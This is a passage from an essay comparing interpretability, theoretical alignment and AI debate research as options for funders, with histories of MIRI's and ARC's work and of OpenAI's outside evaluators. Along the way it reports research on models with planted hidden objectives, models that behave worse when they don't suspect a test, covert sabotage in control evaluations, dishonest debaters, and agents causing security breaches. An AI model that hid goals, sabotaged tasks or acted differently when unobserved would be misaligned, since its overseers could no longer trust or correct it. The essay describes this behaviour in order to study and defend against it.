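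Karnofsky concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise, so he could infer very little from experts' silence. The correction was reasonable, and developers have since built many agents. But he had changed his mind about the danger, and whether MIRI's mathematics would reduce it is a separate question, because a funder can accept that a risk is real and still reject every proposal to deal with it.

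### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

Open Philanthropy examined the mathematics in 2016. At Open Philanthropy's request, MIRI chose five of its best recent papers and results, with a preference for work by newer staff. Four were about logical uncertainty, and one was about how a computer system can reason reliably about programs like itself. Open Philanthropy had each of the first four reviewed by two of its four technical advisers (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei). It also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a member of its staff, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research plans.

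The reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". One exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. The advisers judged that the five pieces together were about what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. They generally didn't think solving the problems MIRI had chosen would be crucial for safety. They agreed most strongly that the work was unlikely to help if AI transformed the world within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks.

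The review had weaknesses. MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made progress, the reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion than they had time for. If so, their reaction was weak evidence about whether MIRI had made progress. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, was also the most optimistic. No outside academic saw the logical induction result, because MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted to keep it confidential.

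Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years and instead recommended $500,000, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget. It justified even this smaller grant partly by its own uncertainty, since MIRI was unusual and few people were qualified to assess it. It also credited MIRI with describing the AI alignment problem early and bringing researchers into the field, and wanted to compensate MIRI's staff for the time spent on the review. Most of these reasons would have applied whatever MIRI's papers contained.

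In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. It explained that a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had reviewed MIRI's logical induction work very positively. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) also highlighted this review. Open Philanthropy was less worried than before that a large grant would look like an endorsement, because it had by then made several other grants in the field. Most of its advisers were still sceptical, and it said only that there was now a more robust case that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable.

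One review is weak evidence for a change of this size, although it covered the result that MIRI considered its best and that the outside academics had not been able to judge. The reviewer could assess whether logical induction was good mathematics much more easily than whether it would ever make an AI system safer, and nobody had new evidence about safety. Open Philanthropy later added $2.65 million over two years, bringing these three grants to about $6.9 million. At $5,000 a life, the best health charities could have saved almost 1,400 people with that money.

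### MIRI's verdict on its own research

MIRI became more pessimistic than its funder. In 2017 it started a new, mostly unpublished line of research. In December 2020 it announced that this research had largely failed, and its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. In January 2024 MIRI said that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It put policy and public communication ahead of research and began campaigning for governments to halt the development of more powerful AI. The group that worked on the foundations of logical induction left later that year.

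MIRI concluded that the work would take longer than the world has, though it didn't retract logical induction and nobody has found the theorem to be false. Open Philanthropy's advisers had likewise expected the research to be of little use if deep learning transformed the world quickly. They were right about the method at least, since all the leading systems of 2026 are large neural networks. A theory of ideal reasoning may eventually prove useful, but a donor in 2016 who expected rapid progress had good reason to fund other work.

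### Whether AI makes theory cheaper

MIRI's reason for giving up was time, and AI systems can now prove theorems that defeated mathematicians for decades. How much this speeds up alignment theory depends on how much of the work consists of proofs. If proofs take a share s of researchers' time and AI makes them a times faster, the whole project takes

(1 − s) + s/a

of the time it took before. If proofs are half the work, even instant proofs only halve the total. If they are nine-tenths of it and AI makes them a hundred times faster, the total falls to 11 per cent.

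"Logical Induction" suggests that definitions are a large part of the work. Garrabrant and colleagues list properties that philosophers and mathematicians had wanted for decades from a reasoner that assigns probabilities to logical claims. They say a major obstacle was that nobody knew what would count as a satisfactory solution. They found one criterion from which many of the properties follow. A theorem prover can't start until somebody has written down a statement to prove, and ARC doesn't yet have such a statement for detecting good results that come from the wrong reasons.

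AI can still help people choose definitions by quickly showing what a bad one implies. In the first version of ARC's conjecture, the explanation could simply state the network's average output and the algorithm could copy it, which made the conjecture trivially true and useless. ARC fixed this by requiring the same explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network. An AI system asked to prove the first version would probably have found the trivial proof at once, and the researchers would have seen their mistake.

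ARC is also in a better position than MIRI was because it has a target that a computer can check. Anyone can run an estimation algorithm on random networks and compare its error and compute use with those of sampling. So ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd have started a public contest to improve ARC's algorithms for random networks. ARC's researchers already use AI extensively, and Christiano is hiring an engineer to automate as much of their work as possible.

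He doesn't expect AI to remove the need for people soon. He warns that AI systems may keep producing "slop" when asked for new concepts or strategic decisions, because their training rewards work that looks good in the short term. People also might not understand a new AI-written theory quickly enough to rely on it. A computer can check that a proof follows from its assumptions, but somebody still has to decide whether those assumptions describe the system a company is about to release.

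## How interpretability and theoretical work compare as things to fund

A donor with $10 million for technical safety research could fund interpretability work on this year's models or theoretical work on problems like ARC's. Without a theory of the risk, nobody can calculate which would save more lives, but five narrower questions have at least partial answers.

### What there is to study

Interpretability researchers work on models that companies have released or are about to release. They can record any activation, change it and run the model again. Theoretical alignment researchers mostly study systems nobody has built, such as an ideal reasoner, or simplified substitutes for real models, such as ARC's networks with random weights.

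The difference between interpretability and theoretical work is smaller for the danger that worries many funders most, which is a model with a long-term plan that it hides from its developers. No released model is known to have such a plan, so Anthropic's researchers had to plant a hidden objective in a model before people could practise finding one. That model is only a substitute for a dangerous one, though a better substitute than a random network because it acts on its objective.

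### Finding out that a result is wrong

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer the calculations inside a network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make it part of the definition that the explanations must be falsifiable. Researchers have in fact falsified a good many. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for AI Frontiers, list several:

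- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model's decision. A 2020 paper found that they barely changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values.
- A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence. With a different set of sentences, the pattern disappeared.
- DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task. Those parts worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

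Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". Their list also shows that others can catch interpretability researchers' mistakes with fairly cheap experiments.

A computer can catch mistakes in a proof more reliably than researchers can catch mistakes in interpretability work, but checking a proof doesn't show whether the theorem was worth proving. When Open Philanthropy had MIRI's work reviewed, the main doubt was whether the problems MIRI had chosen mattered for safety, and no experiment has settled that since.

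A result can be easy to check and still be irrelevant to a catastrophe. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, proposes judging interpretability by whether it leads to concrete decisions outside the field. By that standard, naming a feature counts for little, and showing that a model behaves worse when it doesn't suspect a test counts for more, because the company then has a reason to discount the model's test results.

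### If the risk turns out to be small

Interpretability would be useful even if AI never threatened anyone's survival. Amodei notes that the law requires explanations for some decisions, such as those on mortgages, so opaque models can't be used to make them. He adds that models predict patterns in DNA and proteins that biologists can't yet understand. Any developer would also want to be able to trace unwanted behaviour back to particular training examples. In September 2026 Ai2, a nonprofit that publishes its models along with their training data and methods, described how the interpretability company Goodfire had used them to do this.

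Theoretical alignment research has fewer uses of this kind. Logical induction is interesting mathematics whatever happens with AI, and a good way of estimating rare failures would help engineers who aren't concerned with extinction risk. But a donor who wanted those benefits would probably not fund alignment theory to get them.

### Stronger and differently built systems

Interpretability methods last longer than their findings. A probe trained on one model doesn't work on the next without retraining, and an autoencoder's dictionary applies to one layer of one network, but anyone can train a new probe on any network whose activations they can record. The methods would be useless on a system that wasn't a neural network, and they might become much less useful on a network that represented things in a very different way.

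Only some theoretical work applies more broadly than interpretability. ARC's methods, like interpretability, apply only to neural networks. Logical induction covers any reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, however it is built, but it is this general because it implies very little about how a particular system will behave next week. A theorem that applies to every possible AI is worth funding only if it also rules out something dangerous.

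### Who else would pay

OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four outside organisations that would assess its models from within in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers the same access as employees, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive.

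Goodfire's role differs from that of the other assessors. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo will publish two reports on whether OpenAI's models might covertly work against their developers. Goodfire will help monitor and debug training runs, and though it will publish some findings, its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

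According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'*, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Altman and other leaders reportedly talked to the startup several times in the summer, while their staff were trying to work out how OpenAI's agents had caused security breaches. The price was almost three times what the main philanthropic funders expect to give to all of AI safety in 2026.

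A donor's money does no good if it only replaces someone else's. Suppose an interpretability project does three units of good per dollar and a theoretical project does one. There is an 80 per cent chance that a company would have paid for the interpretability project anyway, while the theoretical project has a 10 per cent chance of finding another funder. The donor's dollar then does an expected 0.6 units of good in interpretability (3 × 0.2) and 0.9 units in theory (1 × 0.9).

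The practical usefulness of interpretability partly weakens the case for donating to it, because the companies that would use it can pay for it themselves. But they won't pay for all of it. They have little reason to publish a finding that one of their models is deceptive, or to pay a rival team to show that their favourite tool doesn't work. A donor who wants to support interpretability should look for projects like these.

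### Debate between AI systems

Some research has features of both kinds. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two AI systems to argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. The idea comes from complexity theory, which studies how hard it is to solve different problems. A judge can't examine every way a chess game could continue from a given position to find out which side should win, but could find out by watching two perfect players finish the game. Similarly, a judge with limited time can in theory settle much harder questions by watching an ideal debate than by checking a single system's argument.

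They tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small network that saw only six pixels of each image. It identified 59 per cent of the digits correctly when the pixels were chosen at random, and 89 per cent when two debaters took turns revealing them. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help from the models.

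Experiments also exposed a weakness in the theory. In debates between people, a dishonest debater could build a long argument containing a mistake that neither side could locate. Theorists have since designed new rules to prevent this and proved that the rules work under certain assumptions. Researchers here have been able to check theory and experiment against each other, and correct both, much faster than they could on a topic with no working models.

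| | Interpretability | Theoretical alignment | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the thing studied exist now? | Yes | Mostly not | Yes, in weak forms |
| Can a wrong result be found out? | Often | In the proofs, but rarely in the choice of problem | Often |
| Is it worth having if the risk is small? | Yes | A little | Yes, for checking AI's answers |
| Would it apply to stronger or different systems? | The methods might | If the assumptions hold | Probably, if honest debaters keep their advantage |
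| Would someone else pay? | Increasingly | Rarely | In part |

### Does understanding a model make it safe?

Interpretability produces knowledge whichever theory of the risk is right, an advantage that no single row of the table shows. Most researchers think that current models are not secretly pursuing plans of their own, but they disagree about why, and their explanations imply different precautions. One commenter under a well-known critique of interpretability hoped that looking inside models would help to decide between these explanations.

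In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie rejected nearly all the ways in which interpretability was supposed to reduce the risk, including auditing models for deception. One of his objections was that successful interpretability might speed up the development of stronger models. He gave less weight to two other complaints, that conceptual progress was more urgent and that researchers mostly explained behaviour after the fact and rarely predicted it. He also thought that AI safety funders gave too much to alignment as a whole and too little to governance.

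Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, strongly disagreed, arguing that nobody can foresee the uses of a real breakthrough. Segerie answered that this argument would justify any research at all. He is right that a funder can't use it to choose between projects. Ngo also conceded that too many junior researchers were probably working on interpretability.

A researcher at Google DeepMind gave a more modest reply, describing interpretability as a bet on creating tools from which people could later build new alignment techniques. Steering is a fair example. Since the critique, researchers have used it to check whether a model's good behaviour depends on suspecting a test. Segerie later wrote that some of his claims had become incorrect and that he was more hopeful about the field, mainly because of sparse autoencoders and methods that read and alter broad patterns of activity. The disappointing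 results for autoencoders weaken part of the case for that revision.

Hendrycks and Hiscott have a more basic objection, which is that any explanation a person can hold in mind must leave out nearly everything about a large model. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. A large model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation takes up less than a kilobyte. The omitted details will include the unusual cases in which danger is most likely.

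A model may have no short description, which is a good argument against trying to explain the whole model. The argument is weaker against using interpretability for one question at a time, because a question such as whether a model detects that it is being tested can still have a short answer. Hendrycks and Hiscott hold a similar view. They want funders to spend less on mechanistic work and prefer representation engineering, which finds and changes patterns across many neurons without explaining each one. Hendrycks helped develop representation engineering, so he isn't neutral, but the success of simple probes and steering supports his view.

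Even a correct explanation removes a danger only if someone uses it to change the model or delay its release, and a company may decline to do either.

### What theory could add

The main case for funding theory is still that it might show which results will hold for untested systems. ARC's approach also avoids Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection about length, because only an algorithm needs to be able to use the explanation.

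One commenter who disagreed with Ngo thought theory was the more direct route to understanding. In this commenter's view, people who want a principled account of deep learning should work on one and use interpretability to find out where it fails. If a theory explains 80 per cent of a model's behaviour, researchers can look inside the model for the cause of the other 20 per cent. Someone else replied with a case that few theorists would have predicted. A network trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello had an internal model of the board. Interpretability researchers found this without a theory to guide their search, and any good theory will now have to explain it.

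The neglect of theory is a better argument for funding it than its record is. Companies can't sell a theorem about ideal reasoners, and universities pay for theories of deep learning but rarely for theories of alignment. But funders may also neglect a field because it isn't promising.

### How funders divide the money

In 2025 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for technical safety research and planned to spend about $40 million on them. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* lists 21 research areas and marks some as favourites and others as having to meet a high bar. They can be sorted roughly as follows:

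| Kind of research | Areas | Favourites | High bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and changing models' behaviour | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Interpretability and more transparent models | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Theory and concepts | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The only favourite topic in the interpretability group is applying its methods to practical problems. One of the four theoretical areas, estimating rare misbehaviour from a model's internals, is close to ARC's work and could also count as interpretability. Debate appears under another favourite topic, control evaluations, in which one team tries to make an AI system sabotage its task and another tries to stop it. Open Philanthropy suggests testing debate this way to see whether it still works when the debaters try to cheat.

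The list gives preferences, not amounts, but the preference for experiments is clear. That preference makes sense for a funder that can't easily judge mathematics and has already had one difficult experience with it. It also means that the largest philanthropic funder is least eager to pay for theoretical work, which is also the work companies are least likely to fund.

The British government's alignment fund, the Alignment Project, is more open to theory. It invites work in complexity theory, game theory, learning theory and cryptography as well as interpretability, with grants of up to £1 million. By early 2026 other backers, including OpenAI, had helped raise the fund from about £15 million to about £27 million. The large funders' totals for 2026 don't separate interpretability from theory, so they don't show how much each now receives.

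### Paying in stages

A funder can start supporting a theoretical programme before deciding whether to pay for all of it. Suppose a programme costs $10 million and has a 10 per cent chance of producing something worth $150 million. Paying for all of it at once gains $5 million on average (0.1 × $150 million − $10 million).

Now suppose the funder pays $1 million for a first result and provides the other $9 million only if it arrives. A programme that will succeed always produces this result, and one that will fail produces it a third of the time. The chance of paying the rest is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3, or 40 per cent, so the average cost falls to $4.6 million and the average gain rises to $10.4 million. The first result also raises the programme's chance of success from 10 to 25 per cent before the funder makes the larger payment.

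The first result can also mislead. If the test rejects half of the programmes that would have succeeded, and success is worth $150 million, funding in stages is worse than paying the full amount at the start.

| Average gain, in $ million | Pay at once | Stages, good test | Stages, test that rejects half the good programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success is worth $150 million | 5 | 10.4 | 3.35 |
| Success is worth $60 million | −4 | 1.4 | −1.15 |

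A good test makes it worth starting a programme that was not worth funding as a whole. It is hard to choose a test whose result is evidence about safety. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a small grant in 2016 and a larger one after a favourable review of its mathematics, but the quality of the mathematics was never the main doubt. For ARC, a better test would be whether its algorithms can beat sampling on trained networks. For an interpretability tool, it would be whether the tool helps investigators find planted behaviour that they miss when they only question the model.

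Funding in stages suits interpretability better than theory, because an interpretability researcher can often get some result within months. A theorist may work for years before producing a result, and a mathematician with a secure university post may not give it up for a six-month grant. ARC's programme is unusually well suited to staged funding for a theoretical project, because Christiano expects that ARC could discover within 6 to 12 months that the programme is failing.

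### What evidence funders could require

Funders could also ask for better evidence before they pay for the next stage. In July 2026 Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposed eight principles for the field, among them openness about data and methods, full reporting of failures, and independent attempts to break a result. The requirements become stricter as more depends on the claim:

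| Type of claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| Early conceptual work | Label conjectures, list the uncertainties, disclose conflicts of interest |
| Results meant to guide research | Plan the analysis in advance, report failures, give others what they need to replicate the work |
| Claims that a method reduces catastrophic or deceptive failures | Independent replication or hostile testing, and an audit of the uncertainties |
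| Claims used to justify releasing a model or making policy | All eight principles |

Navaie checked ten alignment papers as a pilot. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack on its central claim. Navaie did all the scoring, and the sample is so small that the true share of papers with such a check could be as high as 28 per cent. That would still be low for a field whose results may one day help decide whether a company releases a dangerous system.

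The light requirements for conceptual work are sensible, because nobody can replicate an idea that hasn't yet produced a prediction. A funder could give a theorist a small first grant on those terms and set stricter requirements for a larger one. The most useful requirement for a theorem is probably Navaie's, that researchers state what a result does and doesn't imply. Even when a computer has verified the proof, a reader may take a theorem about random networks as reassurance about Claude.

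Few researchers would choose to pay their critics to attempt hostile replications of their work. Navaie suggests selecting claims for independent checking by lottery. If a check costs half as much as the original project and a funder checks one project in five, the total cost rises by only 10 per cent, but every researcher has to prepare for a possible check.

Navaie's rules would also apply to Goodfire. If OpenAI used Goodfire's findings to justify releasing a model, Goodfire would have to let an independent team test them. It would also have to disclose that Anthropic is one of its investors and that OpenAI had considered buying it.
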